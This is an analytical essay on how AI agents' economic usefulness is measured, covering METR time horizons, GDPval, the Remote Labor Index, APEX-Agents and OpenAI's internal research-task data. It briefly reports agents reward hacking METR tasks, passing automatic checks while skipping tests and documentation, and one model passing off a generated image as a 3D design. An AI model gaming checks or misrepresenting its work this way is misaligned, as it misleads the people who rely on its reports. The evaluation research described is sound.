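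Agent use was also still growing quickly when the August data ended. In *The Shift to Agentic AI*, Johnston, Holtz and colleagues (2026) report that the number of active users of Codex, OpenAI's agent, grew more than fivefold in the first half of 2026. The share of individual users who gave Codex at least one task that would take an experienced person more than eight hours rose almost tenfold. Many firms in the August data therefore had little time to learn to use agents for tasks that long.

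In *What is the impact of AI on productivity?*, the economist Alex Imas argues that better tools, training and reorganisation will soon make the gains visible in aggregate data. Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026), based on 66 interviews at 58 companies that use Claude, offers some support. It found that the most valuable uses often involved reorganising roles and workplaces around AI. The companies reported few layoffs but less hiring. Anthropic sells Claude, and interviews can't establish how many people a company would have hired without it. Still, slower hiring could take years to show up in employment totals. If 10% of a firm's staff leave each year and it replaces only half of them, its workforce shrinks by 5% in the first year without any layoffs.

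Time alone won't remove the review bottleneck, though. In the November version of Chen and Stratton's study, pull requests took 56% longer to go from submission to approval after firms adopted agents, so reviewers were still struggling to keep up even as finished work increased. Companies could fix this by, for instance, asking for smaller submissions or letting low-risk changes through with only automatic tests. AI could also help by writing code that needs less repair or by reviewing code reliably. Eastwood's *AI boosts worker productivity* reports that researchers expect AI to be able to address such bottlenecks as it improves.

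Chen and Stratton simulated how the speed of code review would affect software output. In their model, if review continues at its current pace, output rises by 58% by 2031 and then levels off. If review speeds up as much as coding, output rises by 341%. These scenarios are not forecasts, and they depend on estimates from the first years of agent use. They suggest that slow review is a serious but not permanent limit on output. Following the earliest adopters for several more years would provide the most useful evidence. If the problem is slow adjustment, their review times should fall while finished output keeps rising. If output levels off while code keeps piling up for review, better coding tools alone won't be enough to raise it further.

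## METR's time horizon and the messiness of real work

Code review would be less of a bottleneck if AI agents could finish long jobs alone to a standard that reviewers accept. METR's time horizon is the best-known measure of how long a job they can finish, although a program rather than a reviewer usually marks the work. Because the measure is in hours of human labour, it seems much more relevant to the economy than an exam score. Its actual relevance depends on how closely METR's tasks resemble people's jobs.

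### How METR calculates the horizon

METR starts with a set of tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that each task is self-contained, with clear instructions and a result that a program can score. METR pays skilled professionals with an average of about five years' experience to do the tasks as fast as they can.

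METR calculates a task's human time as the geometric mean of the times taken in successful attempts. If one person takes one hour and another takes four, the geometric mean is two hours (the square root of 1 × 4). Nguyen and Fithian (2026) report in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* that people typically make about four attempts at each task. For 29% of the tasks, METR used an expert's figure because it could not get a valid time from the attempts, often because too few people succeeded.

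An AI agent then attempts each task six times. METR checks the attempts for reward hacking, in which an agent exploits a flaw in the scoring instead of doing the task. It then fits a logistic curve to the successes and failures:

log(p / (1 − p)) = α − β × log₂(t)

Here p is the agent's chance of success and t is the human time in minutes. A more capable agent has a higher α, and β measures how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. At the 50% horizon, p / (1 − p) is 1 and its logarithm is zero, so t = 2^(α/β). At the 80% horizon, p / (1 − p) is 4 and its natural logarithm is about 1.39, so t = 2^((α − 1.39)/β).

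For an agent with α = 4.9 and β = 0.7, the 50% horizon is 2^7, or 128 minutes, and the 80% horizon is 32 minutes.

| Time a human expert needs | Agent's predicted success |
| --- | --- |
| 8 minutes | 94% |
| 32 minutes | 80% |
| 2 hours 8 minutes | 50% |
| 8 hours 32 minutes | 20% |
| 34 hours 8 minutes | 6% |

The logistic curve summarises results conveniently but doesn't explain why agents fail. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026) applied METR's method to Project Euler's mathematical programming puzzles and compared the logistic curve with one on which success decays exponentially with the time humans take, as Ord's constant failure rate would imply. Both curves ranked the AI models in nearly the same order and gave horizons of similar size. The horizons depended on the puzzles and on whose times counted as the human baseline, so they were not fixed properties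 of the models.

When METR introduced the measure in March 2025, Kwa and colleagues reported that the leading models almost always succeeded at tasks that took people less than 4 minutes, but succeeded less than 10% of the time at tasks that took more than about 4 hours. The longest horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019.

### Why an eight-hour horizon isn't an eight-hour workday

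The hours in an agent's time horizon measure how difficult a task is for people, not how long the agent works. Agents typically finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people. METR also warns that an agent with an eight-hour horizon could not do everything a professional does in a working day.

One reason is that the people METR timed had never seen the project before. METR compares them to new hires or freelance contractors. Suppose a bug takes a newcomer eight hours to fix but takes someone who knows the code two. An agent with an eight-hour horizon has an even chance of fixing it, but the fix would replace only two hours of the expert's work. METR's first developer trial, in which AI slowed down people working on code they knew well, is consistent with this.

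The horizon also applies only to the kinds of work METR tested. METR found similar exponential growth in other fields, but the horizons were very different, and it expects them to vary by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable tasks. Most jobs are messier than the tests because they involve other people and results that no program can score.

Even on METR's own tasks, a 50% horizon is an average over tasks an agent does reliably and others it can't do. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that took people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. This is closer to the more useful of Narayanan's two patterns, though retries can't fix the persistent failures. Nguyen and Fithian found that across all the models, 83% of sets of repeated attempts at a task were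 either all successes or all failures, compared with the 60% or so they would have expected if attempts had been independent.

METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon, which is what a firm would want to know before it stopped checking an agent's work. Estimating one would take many more very short tasks. A few broken tasks could also ruin the estimate. If the scoring rejected correct answers on 2% of the tasks, even a perfect agent would score only 98%.

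The horizon can also make AI look less useful than it is. METR counts a thousand one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because people could easily divide them up. Many jobs consist largely of short, separate tasks. A clerk who processes thirty insurance claims a day, at 15 minutes each, does a full day's work but never an eight-hour task. To take over that work, an agent would need to do 15-minute tasks very reliably and have access to the right files, and a longer horizon would add little.

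### How uncertain the hours are

Few of METR's tasks were long enough to test the best models of 2026. In January 2026 METR expanded its set from 170 tasks to 228 and raised the number that take people eight hours or more from 14 to 31. It had timed people on only five of those 31, and the other times were estimates.

Adding tasks made the horizon estimates more precise, but they remained very uncertain. The first estimate for Claude Opus 4.5 was 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to more than 20 hours. The METR staff member who explained this estimate had no idea whether the true horizon was 3.5 or 6.5 hours (METR, 2026). With the new tasks, the estimate rose to 5 hours 20 minutes and the interval narrowed to about 3 to 12 hours.

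When METR changed its tasks, the trend also changed. The time horizon estimate for one version of GPT-4 fell by 57%, while the estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%. As a result, the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty, so part of the apparent speed of progress depends on which tasks METR includes.

Claude Opus 4.6, released soon afterwards, had an estimated horizon of about 12 hours, with an interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra (2026) explains in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that METR's tests were nearly saturated, meaning the best models could do all but a few of the tasks. Of 19 software tasks estimated to take people more than eight hours, Opus 4.6 solved 14 at least some of the time and four reliably. In May, METR added a warning that it could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours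 with these tasks.

Cotra, who works at METR, doesn't take the 12 hours literally, but she concluded that she had underestimated AI. By then, AI agents had built a web browser and a C compiler (a program that translates C code into instructions a computer can run), jobs that would take one person weeks or months. The results were imperfect, but Cotra says they were better than the agents' measured horizons suggested. Both jobs had very clear specifications, so they are evidence that the horizon can be too low for tidy work, but they provide little evidence about messy work.

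The human times are another source of error. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reran METR's analysis under different assumptions about these times. METR leaves out failed human attempts when it calculates how long a task takes, but if someone gives up after six hours, that is some evidence that the task takes longer. Including the failures raised horizons by 28% to 47%.

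ErnestScribbler also asked what would happen if the people METR timed were unusually fast or slow as a group. An error as large as the typical difference between two people would change every horizon by a factor of 2.3, so a ten-hour horizon could really be about 4 or 23 hours. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, which makes sense because multiplying all the horizons by the same number leaves the growth rate unchanged. The growth rate would be wrong if the bias varied with task length, for example if METR had given its hardest tasks to its best people. ErnestScribbler could not test for this without more data from METR.

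A more basic objection concerns the tasks themselves. *How to game the METR plot* (2025), a post on the forum LessWrong, pointed out that only 14 tasks fell in the range of lengths that then mattered most for the leading models. An agent that solved two more of them would raise its success rate in that range by 14 percentage points. Most were cybersecurity puzzles or machine learning tasks, which AI companies deliberately train their models to do. Companies have commercial reasons to want models that program better, and the post doesn't accuse them of training to improve their position on METR's chart. But if training improves exactly the skills METR tests, horizons will grow faster than the ability to do work that nobody trains models for.

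### Messier tasks and stricter marking

METR has tried several ways to find out how much its tidy tasks overstate AI's ability to do real work. In the 2025 paper that introduced the time horizon, Kwa and colleagues rated tasks for messiness, meaning features of real work that tests tend to remove, such as unclear goals and missing context. Agents did worse on the messier tasks. But every task had to be clear enough for a program to score, so the study compared tidy tasks only with slightly less tidy ones. Much ordinary work is messier than anything in the set, and the ratings can't show how much worse agents would do on it.

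Another approach is to keep the task the same and change the scoring. In later work, METR compared automatic scoring with holistic scoring, which is based on whether the whole piece of work is good enough to use. METR reported that agents did substantially worse under holistic scoring. For example, the agents that left out documentation and tests on the developer trial's projects could often pass an automatic check that the code worked, but would fail a holistic review.

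In a METR study, project maintainers rejected about half of the solutions that had passed SWE-bench Verified's automatic tests. Their reasons included poor code quality and violations of project conventions, according to *AI Time Horizons Double Every Seven Months, METR Study Shows* (2026).

If an agent lost half its successes, its time horizon would fall by far more than half. Suppose maintainers rejected half of the passing solutions from the agent in the earlier table, regardless of task length. The agent would produce acceptable work on 25% of tasks that take people about two hours. Even on eight-minute tasks, its success rate would be only 47%, so its 50% horizon would fall from 128 minutes to zero.

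Real rejection rates probably vary with task length, since a one-line fix offers few opportunities to break a convention. Maintainers also reject code written by people, so some rejections reflect strict standards rather than a weakness peculiar to AI. And a rejected solution may need only ten minutes of tidying, so rejections matter most to a firm that wants the agent to work alone.

### Equal multiples, unequal steps

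METR's chart has a logarithmic scale, so an improvement from 3 minutes to 30 takes up as much room as one from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Nguyen and Fithian, statisticians at the University of California, Berkeley, asked whether these tenfold increases represent equal gains in ability. They reanalysed METR's results for 26 AI models on 228 tasks.

METR's formula assumes that each doubling of human time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian replaced this assumption with a flexible curve, f, which converts human time into difficulty for AI:

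log(p / (1 − p)) = α − β × f(log₂ t)

Each AI model has its own α, but they all share β and f. The only restriction on f's overall direction is that tasks can't become easier as they get longer. In a fuller version, each task also has its own difficulty, which may be higher or lower than its length would predict. That version allows for similarities between related tasks and for repeated attempts tending to have the same result.

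The curve was close to a straight line over most of the range but nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes. Within that stretch, tasks that took people much longer were hardly any harder for AI, so a small gain in ability could raise a model's horizon from 2 minutes to 30. For example, if a 3-minute task had a difficulty of 10 in arbitrary units, a 30-minute task 11 and a 5-hour task 15, a model would need one more unit of ability for the first tenfold increase in its horizon and four more for the second.

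To check that the flexible curve wasn't just fitting noise, Nguyen and Fithian split the groups of related tasks into five parts and predicted the results for each part from the other four. Both of their versions predicted better than the straight line on all 12 measures of accuracy. Most of the improvement came from models with horizons between 2 and 15 minutes, which are from the GPT-4 era. For the strongest models, the old and new curves are nearly the same.

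Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute that horizons have grown exponentially. They also found that each model's α, rescaled to fit METR's chart, matches METR's published horizons almost exactly, and more closely than their own corrected horizons do. So the chart seems to be a good measure of the models' overall ability at METR's tasks, even where the minutes on its axis are misleading.

The reanalysis matters more for future models. Nobody knows whether the curve is flat or steep for tasks longer than those in the set, which go up to about 30 hours. If it is flat between a week and a month, horizons could quadruple with little real progress, but if it is steep, models could improve a lot while their horizons barely grew. The exponential trend so far doesn't show which is true, because it comes from tasks of other lengths.

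For some kinds of work, the time a task takes a human may not be a useful scale for measuring AI ability. METR found that it was a poor predictor of AI's success at understanding videos, and according to Nguyen and Fithian, a 2026 study by Mertens and colleagues found the same across a broad range of economically relevant tasks. If an AI model fails at five-minute tasks about as often as at hour-long ones, a task length can't describe the limit of what it can do. The reanalysis also assumes that METR's tasks represent the work people care about, so better statistics can't solve the problem of messiness.

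### The November 2026 update

METR updated its measurements on 20 November 2026 with a report by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, which focuses on abilities that could speed up AI research. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR added some tasks that would take people far longer than the old ones and others that are more open-ended.

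Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that would take a person about a working week, and that the length of task the leading models can manage doubles about every 3.6 months. That is about a tenfold increase a year, compared with a little over threefold when the doubling time was seven months. In January, Cotra's median forecast for the longest horizon at the end of 2026 was 24 hours.

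Most of the human times in the new set are estimates, because paying several experts to spend a week or more on the same task is expensive. Overestimating every time by the same factor wouldn't change the doubling time, but errors that grow with task length would. If someone overestimates a one-day task by a quarter, for example, they might overestimate a one-month task by half, and horizons would then seem to grow faster than they do.

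The open-ended tasks depend more on judgement. In one, METR asked AI models to design new evaluations of AI. A good evaluation has to measure something important that existing tests miss, and no program can check whether it does. METR's own researchers scored the designs and judged none of them useful. In another task, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

The models have improved at designing evaluations, though. A year earlier METR had rated them "clearly below the bar", while newer ones such as Claude Opus 5.5 reached "borderline above the bar". Even so, none of the designs was found to be useful, perhaps because a borderline design can still need so much work that a researcher would rather start again. The ratings have no units, so nobody can tell whether judgement is improving more slowly than the ability to do long programming tasks or started from a lower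 level.

Slower progress would fit Narayanan's argument that AI improves fastest where a computer can check the result. Much of the improvement in mathematics and programming comes from reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful attempts. This method is harder to use for decisions such as which research project to start, because success may be hard to define and take months to become clear. According to Newsroom America, Kapoor welcomed METR's more creative tests and was not surprised that models did worse on them.

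METR has too few judgement tasks to estimate a trend. Faisal writes that Matt Putz, a contributor to the report, told MIT Technology Review that such tasks are much harder to study and especially to quantify. Estimating a time horizon requires many tasks of different lengths and a clear line between success and failure, so METR's method is least suited to the tasks that METR most needs to add.

People also disagree about how to extend the trend beyond these tests. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) argues from company data that horizons on real research work are far shorter than the chart implies.

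Epoch AI's more direct test, in which AI models try tasks from its own staff's work, gave similar reason for caution in late 2026. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of the six models tested met the standard Epoch expects of an employee. The six included Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, the two highest-scoring models on the Epoch Capabilities Index. One organisation's tasks are a small sample, and work below that standard can still be useful. But a manager who read only METR's chart would probably have expected at least one model to pass.

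## Tests built from paid work: GDPval and the Remote Labor Index

In October 2025 two research teams published benchmarks built from paid work, with people instead of programs judging the results. OpenAI built GDPval, in which the best AI model matched or beat experienced professionals in 47.6% of comparisons (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025). The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, and Scale AI, a company that supplies training data, built the Remote Labor Index (RLI), in which the best AI agent completed only 2.5% of freelance projects to a standard a client would accept (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025).

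### How GDPval works

OpenAI's team started with the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of US GDP. Within each sector, they picked the occupations with the highest total earnings among those where at least 60% of tasks are digital, weighting tasks by measures such as importance and frequency. Workers in the 44 selected occupations together earn about $3 trillion a year.

Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote 30 GDPval tasks per occupation, based on their own work. Each task consists of a request, often with files attached, and a deliverable that an expert produced. The tasks take an expert about seven hours on average. OpenAI published 220 of the 1,320 tasks and based its reported scores on those.

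To grade an AI model, an expert in the same occupation read the request and ranked unlabelled deliverables, one of which was made by a human. Each comparison took more than an hour. The grading wasn't perfectly blind, since models have recognisable styles and Grok sometimes referred to itself by name. It was also fairly subjective, as two experts grading the same deliverable agreed only 71% of the time.

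The "win or tie" rate is the share of comparisons in which the grader preferred the AI's work or rated the two as equal. Ties count for both sides, so a rate of 50% is slightly below parity. If 14% of comparisons are ties, two equally good competitors each win 43%, so each has a win-or-tie rate of 57%.

Graders also reward presentation. GPT-5 did best on accuracy, but Claude Opus 4.1, which stood out for layout and formatting, had the highest overall score. When the researchers prompted GPT-5 to check its files thoroughly, mainly for formatting errors, its win rate rose by five percentage points.

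### How the Remote Labor Index works

Mazeika and colleagues bought finished projects from freelancers on Upwork, an online marketplace, for an average of $41 each. They collected 550 this way, added some from elsewhere, and kept 240 after checking and cleaning. Each project includes a brief, the input files and the work the professional delivered. On average, the original work took 28.9 hours and cost $633, but the medians were 11.5 hours and $200. Much of the work is video, 3D modelling, graphic design, architecture or audio.

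The Remote Labor Index leaves out work that requires talking to the client or working in a team, and work whose success takes time to judge, such as improving a website's search ranking. It also leaves out content writing because AI could already do many of those projects, so the 2.5% understates how much freelance work AI could do in 2025.

Evaluators compare the AI's work with the freelancer's and decide whether a "reasonable client" would accept it as satisfying the brief at least as well. If the freelancer's work has a minor flaw, they forgive the same flaw in the AI's. Three evaluators vote on each project, and the share of projects that pass is the automation rate.

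At launch the best agent, Manus, passed about six projects. It would have earned $1,720 out of a possible $143,991. Across all the agents, 46% of deliverables were of poor quality, 36% were incomplete and 18% had corrupted files. Some videos lasted 8 seconds instead of 8 minutes.

### A price quote and a pair of earbuds

Brand and Burnham summarise a GDPval task in which an account manager at a medical equipment manufacturer prepares a quote for a prospective client. The AI gets the client's request and a spreadsheet of prices. It has to find the relevant World Health Organization standards online, choose products that meet them, add up the prices and produce a spreadsheet. A grader then compares this quote with a professional's. If one includes equipment that doesn't meet the standards, the grader should prefer the other, but if both are correct, the grader may choose the one with the clearer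 layout. The task leaves out other work a real account manager might have to do, such as asking what the client can afford or getting a discount approved.

One RLI project is to make five short animations advertising a new set of earbuds. The AI gets five images, which show the earbuds from different angles, the replaceable battery and the charging case. It has to work out the shape of the earbuds from these flat images, build a 3D model, and animate features such as swapping the battery. The client wants the model files as well as the videos, so a video generator alone wouldn't be enough. The freelancer reported spending 60 hours on the project, and GPT-5's attempt at it failed.

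A mistake in the quote could cost as much as one in the earbud animations, but the quote mostly requires reading, searching and arithmetic, which language models do well. To check the animations, an AI has to watch them and spot errors such as an earbud that changes shape between clips.

### Why one model scored 39% and 2%

GPT-5 took both tests in 2025. Its win rate on GDPval was 39%, but its automation rate on the RLI was 1.7%.

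In both tests, the AI receives everything it needs at the start, works alone and submits once. Because both tests share these conditions, they don't explain this gap, though they probably raise both scores. Patwardhan and colleagues tested the effect of supplied context by cutting GDPval's prompts to 42% of their length, leaving out details such as where to find data in the files. GPT-5 did worse, mainly because it struggled to work out the missing context.

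The type of work matters much more. GDPval consists mostly of research and writing, typically delivered as documents and spreadsheets, while the RLI excludes most writing and includes many visual and audio projects. The few RLI projects that AI completed in 2025 fit this explanation. They included reports, logos, sound effects and interactive charts, which AI can make by writing text or code or using an image or audio generator.

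According to Brand and Burnham, the RLI agents also had a one-hour limit and little of the relevant software. Some of them used Linux computers, which don't run professional programs such as Photoshop. A human freelancer would also struggle to animate earbuds under those conditions.

Differences in judging probably explain little of the gap between the two benchmarks. A GDPval grader compares the AI's work with a human's, so the AI can lose even when its work is usable. An RLI evaluator also compares the two, but judges whether a client would accept the AI's work. When other experts reviewed a sample of GPT-5's losses on GDPval, they rated about 29% as bad or catastrophic. If that sample was typical and all the wins were usable, about 82% of GPT-5's GDPval work was usable (1 − 0.61 × 0.29, where 0.61 is its loss rate). Judging GDPval by usability would therefore have widened the gap.

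Length isn't an obvious cause either, although RLI projects take people about four times as long as GDPval tasks. AI did worse on GDPval's longer tasks, but the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that newer models' success on the RLI does not fall as projects get longer. AI still fails at transcribing music, which a skilled person can do quickly, yet it takes minutes to do some coding that takes people hours. For this reason, the Center doesn't calculate a time horizon from the RLI.

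### The rise to 15.8%

By July 2026 Claude Fable 5 had an automation rate of 15.8% on the RLI, followed by Claude Opus 4.8 at 8.3% and GPT-5.5 at 6.3%. Accounting only for sampling error, Fable 5's true rate is between about 11% and 20%, so sampling error doesn't explain the improvement since the benchmark's launch. The newest models of late 2026 would probably do better.

Some of the improvement came from a better test setup. Agents now had up to 24 hours per project, more than 30 professional applications and a powerful graphics processor when they needed one. A second AI agent criticised each draft as a demanding client would, and the first agent revised it. The spending limit per project was $150 for Fable 5 and $50 for the other two, up from $30 in the earlier tests described in Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*. The published results don't separate the effect of these changes from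 that of better models. The combined result is more useful to a client deciding whether to use AI, but it is a poor measure of how fast the models themselves improved.

The higher spending also affects whether AI is cheaper than a freelancer. If Fable 5 spent the full $150 on every project, each acceptable deliverable would cost about $950 in computing (150 / 0.158), more than the average freelance project's cost of $633. The actual cost is lower because most projects don't reach the limit, but a client would also have to review about six deliverables to find one worth accepting.

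AI can't yet do that checking. The Center for AI Safety built an AI judge and adjusted it until it matched human evaluators on older models. On newer models it passed far too much work, including 17.9% of GPT-5.5's and 18.8% of Opus 4.8's. For a bathroom redesign project, GPT-5.5 submitted a realistic picture from an image generator, although its 3D model was crude and untextured. To catch this, a judge has to open the 3D model in design software and look at it, which current AI does unreliably.

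### APEX-Agents and cluttered offices

GDPval and the RLI give the AI only the files it needs. *APEX-Agents* (Vidgen, Mann and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark from the recruitment company Mercor that also tests whether AI can find the right files. Professionals in investment banking, consulting and corporate law spent five to ten days acting out 33 invented projects, with roles such as partner, analyst and customer. The emails, spreadsheets and documents they produced, 166 files per project on average, became the setting for 480 tasks.

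In one task, the AI has to decide whether a data breach exposed personal data as European law defines it. The relevant files are mixed in with papers about an unrelated client and about privacy laws from outside Europe. An AI judge marks each answer against a checklist of about four criteria per task, and an answer passes only if it meets all of them. This judge is much more dependable than the RLI's. It agreed with human experts on 98.5% of criteria, probably because it only has to check specific facts.

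The best model at launch, Gemini 3 Flash, passed 24% of tasks. GPT-5.2 passed 23% on an average attempt, 40% at least once in eight attempts, and 11% all eight times, which illustrates the capability-reliability gap. A firm that could recognise a correct attempt would get much more from GPT-5.2 than one that had to rely on the first.

These tasks take professionals only one to two hours, so unusual length doesn't explain the low scores. But the scores probably understate how well AI does typical office work, because the professionals tested the tasks on leading models while writing them and made them harder.

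| Benchmark | Best score at launch | Later best score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GDPval (wins and ties) | 47.6%, Claude Opus 4.1, October 2025 | 74%, GPT-5.2 Pro, February 2026 |
| Remote Labor Index | 2.5%, Manus, October 2025 | 15.8%, Claude Fable 5, July 2026 |
| APEX-Agents | 24%, Gemini 3 Flash, January 2026 | 30%, Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 |

The February scores, from Brand and Burnham, are now several model generations old. For later APEX-Agents results, *Is Bash All You Need?* (2026) points out that Mercor's public ranking uses maximum reasoning effort and the latest set of tools, so its scores aren't comparable with those from other set-ups.

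Snorkel AI's *Agents' Last Exam v1.1*, a similar benchmark with more recent results, ranks models on 122 long professional tasks in 55 sub-industries. Gemini 4 Carbon leads with a pass rate of 45.9%, ahead of Claude Opus 5.5 at 43.4% and GPT-6 Astra at 42.6%.

### Which jobs the tests leave out

*How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?* (Wang, Vijayvargiya et al., 2026) compared 43 AI agent benchmarks, including GDPval and the RLI, with the US labour market. The researchers, from Carnegie Mellon and Stanford, used GPT-5 to match benchmark tasks to occupations and skills in O*NET, a US government database of what people do at work. Human reviewers checked a sample of 90 tasks and agreed with about 90% of the matches.

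Most of the benchmark tasks belong to computing and mathematics, a field that employs 7.6% of American workers. Other fields that involve a lot of computer work get little attention.

| Field | Share of work that is digital | Share of benchmark tasks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Management | 88% | 1.4% |
| Architecture and engineering | 71% | 0.7% |
| Law | 70% | 0.3% |

Benchmarks also cover skills unevenly. Many tasks involve finding information or working with computers, while very few involve dealing with other people, which nearly every job requires. Like Epoch AI, Wang and colleagues think benchmark builders favour what is easy to measure.

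GDPval covers the broadest range of work of the 43 benchmarks, but its tasks touch only 48% of the fields and 59% of the skills. The RLI covers 22% and 17%, though the comparison is unfair because nearly all its projects are private and the team could examine only nine. Coverage is also a generous measure, since a field counts as covered if it has a single task. The study didn't include APEX-Agents, whose 160 legal tasks would have more than tripled the number of legal examples.

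### The cost of checking

OpenAI's experts needed 404 minutes on average to do one of the published GDPval tasks and 109 minutes to review an AI's attempt. Patwardhan and colleagues used these figures to estimate how much time AI would save. In one of their scenarios, an expert lets the AI try once, reviews the result, and does the whole task by hand if it isn't good enough. The expected time is

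M + R + (1 − w) × H

where M is the AI's working time, R the review time, H the time the expert needs alone, and w the share of AI deliverables good enough to keep. GPT-5 took about 4.5 minutes, and w was 39%, so the expected time is 4.5 + 109 + 0.61 × 404, or about 360 minutes.

GPT-5 works 90 times as fast as the expert, but an expert who uses it finishes only 1.12 times as fast as one working alone. The table repeats the calculation for higher values of w, with GPT-5's other figures unchanged.

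| Share of AI work good enough to keep | Expected time | Speed-up |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 12.5% (GPT-4o) | 464 minutes | 0.87 times |
| 39% (GPT-5) | 360 minutes | 1.12 times |
| 74% | 219 minutes | 1.85 times |
| 100%, but the expert still checks | 114 minutes | 3.6 times |

With GPT-4o, the expert would have been faster working alone. If fewer than about 28% of the deliverables are good, reviewing them all takes more time than the good ones save.

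The formula is too pessimistic in some ways. An expert would usually repair a flawed draft instead of starting again, and would review faster with practice. The formula also leaves out the time firms spend reviewing work by people. But it assumes that the reviewer notices every bad deliverable, and it leaves out the damage from those that slip through.

The damage from a model's worst errors could outweigh the savings from using it. Experts rated about 3% of GPT-5's losses, or nearly 2% of all its deliverables, as catastrophic, for example because it insulted a customer or gave a wrong diagnosis. An expert's time on a task costs $361 on average, so if nobody caught these errors and each cost the firm more than about $20,000, the expected damage per task would exceed the cost of the expert. Newer models may make fewer such errors, but a higher win rate doesn't show that, because graders compare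 quality and don't add up the harm.

### Colleagues, changing instructions and responsibility

Much of a professional's day doesn't produce a deliverable. Vidgen and colleagues surveyed 227 bankers, consultants and lawyers, who said they spent 47% of their time on the core activities of their jobs and 28% on meetings and communication. The rest was administration, learning and unproductive time. None of the three benchmarks tests whether an AI can notice that a client is unhappy or persuade a colleague to share a file.

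The instructions in these tests also never change. In real work, a client who sees the first version of the earbud animation may decide that the battery matters more than the case. Asking questions can prevent hours of wasted work, but the APEX-Agents instructions forbid the AI to ask for clarification. An AI that could ask might do better in a real office than in these tests, or worse if it misunderstood the answers.

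Someone must also take responsibility for the work. A freelancer who delivers a bad floor plan can lose the fee and future clients, and a lawyer can lose the right to practise. An AI agent faces no such consequences, so the person who uses its work has to accept the risk or spend time checking it. Better deliverables reduce this risk, but a benchmark score doesn't determine who bears the loss when the work is wrong.

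*JobBench* (2026) objects that GDPval and the RLI select work mainly by its economic value, and therefore present AI as a replacement for people. The criticism is fair if the benchmarks are used to decide which AI tools to build, since workers may want help with chores that earn little. It doesn't make the benchmarks worse at measuring whether AI can do the work they contain.

### What a near-perfect score would mean

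An AI model that won or tied nearly every comparison on GDPval could produce a wide range of documents and spreadsheets at least as well as experienced professionals, given full instructions and the necessary files. That would be valuable, but if experts still spent 109 minutes checking each result, they would work only 3.6 times as fast. If that speedup applied to all core activities, which take up 47% of professionals' time, the whole job would go about 1.5 times as fast. This estimate is generous, because core activities include tasks like presenting to customers. How much of the gain reached a firm's finished output would depend on pass-through.

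A near-perfect RLI score would be stronger evidence that AI could replace workers, because each project is a whole commission and clients already buy such work from strangers online. Many designers, animators and 3D modellers would have reason to worry about their income. Mazeika and colleagues caution that such an AI might still do worse than people at the work they excluded, such as tutoring and managing projects. They also argue that an AI able to do all current remote work would probably be general enough to learn new jobs as they appeared. That is plausible if the AI didn't succeed because it had trained on similar projects, but a score on 240 projects couldn't prove it.

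The market may also change before any AI gets a near-perfect score. The RLI's projects are fixed, while clients can ask for something different once AI makes the old work cheap. OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier*, a November 2026 study with Upwork, reports that demand for freelance work is shifting and that AI-related projects have larger budgets and involve more hours. Both companies benefit from that message, and the larger projects don't show that freelancers who lose work get the new projects. But an AI that could do every project in the RLI might still leave freelancers with plenty of work if clients had moved on to projects outside the benchmark.

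## What AI companies report about their own research work

The companies that build AI have fewer obstacles to using it than almost anyone else. Their staff know the models well, swap tips with colleagues and pay nothing for heavy use, and their managers want them to use more. If an AI agent fails at a task at one of these companies, slow diffusion is unlikely to be the reason. OpenAI and Google have published data on how agents perform at their researchers' real tasks, and METR has examined Anthropic from the inside. The results are also relevant to the claim in *AI 2027* that AI could improve itself without waiting for slower adopters.

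### How OpenAI judged its agents' work

OpenAI's post *Research acceleration* (6 September 2026) covers the whole research organisation, including managers and people who build infrastructure. The tasks are requests that these people made to coding agents during their work, so they were not selected for being easy to mark. OpenAI grouped them by an estimate of how long each would take a person. An AI classifier then judged whether the agent had succeeded.

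OpenAI left out tasks whose outcome was uncertain, which could substantially change the reported success rate. For example, if agents clearly succeed at 40 out of 100 tasks, clearly fail at 40, and the outcome of the other 20 is uncertain, the reported success rate would be 50%, but the true rate could be anything from 40% to 60%.

The September figures also included successes in which a researcher had stepped in to help. More than half of the successes on tasks of four to eight hours involved at least one intervention. In a follow-up on 18 November, OpenAI used an updated method and reported how often agents finished without human help. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives the results.

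| Estimated time for a person | Unaided success, March 2026 | Unaided success, October 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

Success also varied with the kind of work. Between August and mid-October, agents succeeded without help at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs for problems, but at only 25% of tasks that involved writing the code that runs finished models for users.

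OpenAI warns that researchers may have changed what they delegate, so better agents may not explain all of the improvement. If a fifth of the tasks were monitoring and the rest were the harder kind of coding, agents with these success rates would complete 36% overall. If monitoring grew to three fifths, the same agents would complete 57%. A shift like this may have happened, since the September post lists monitoring among the uses that had grown notably since January.

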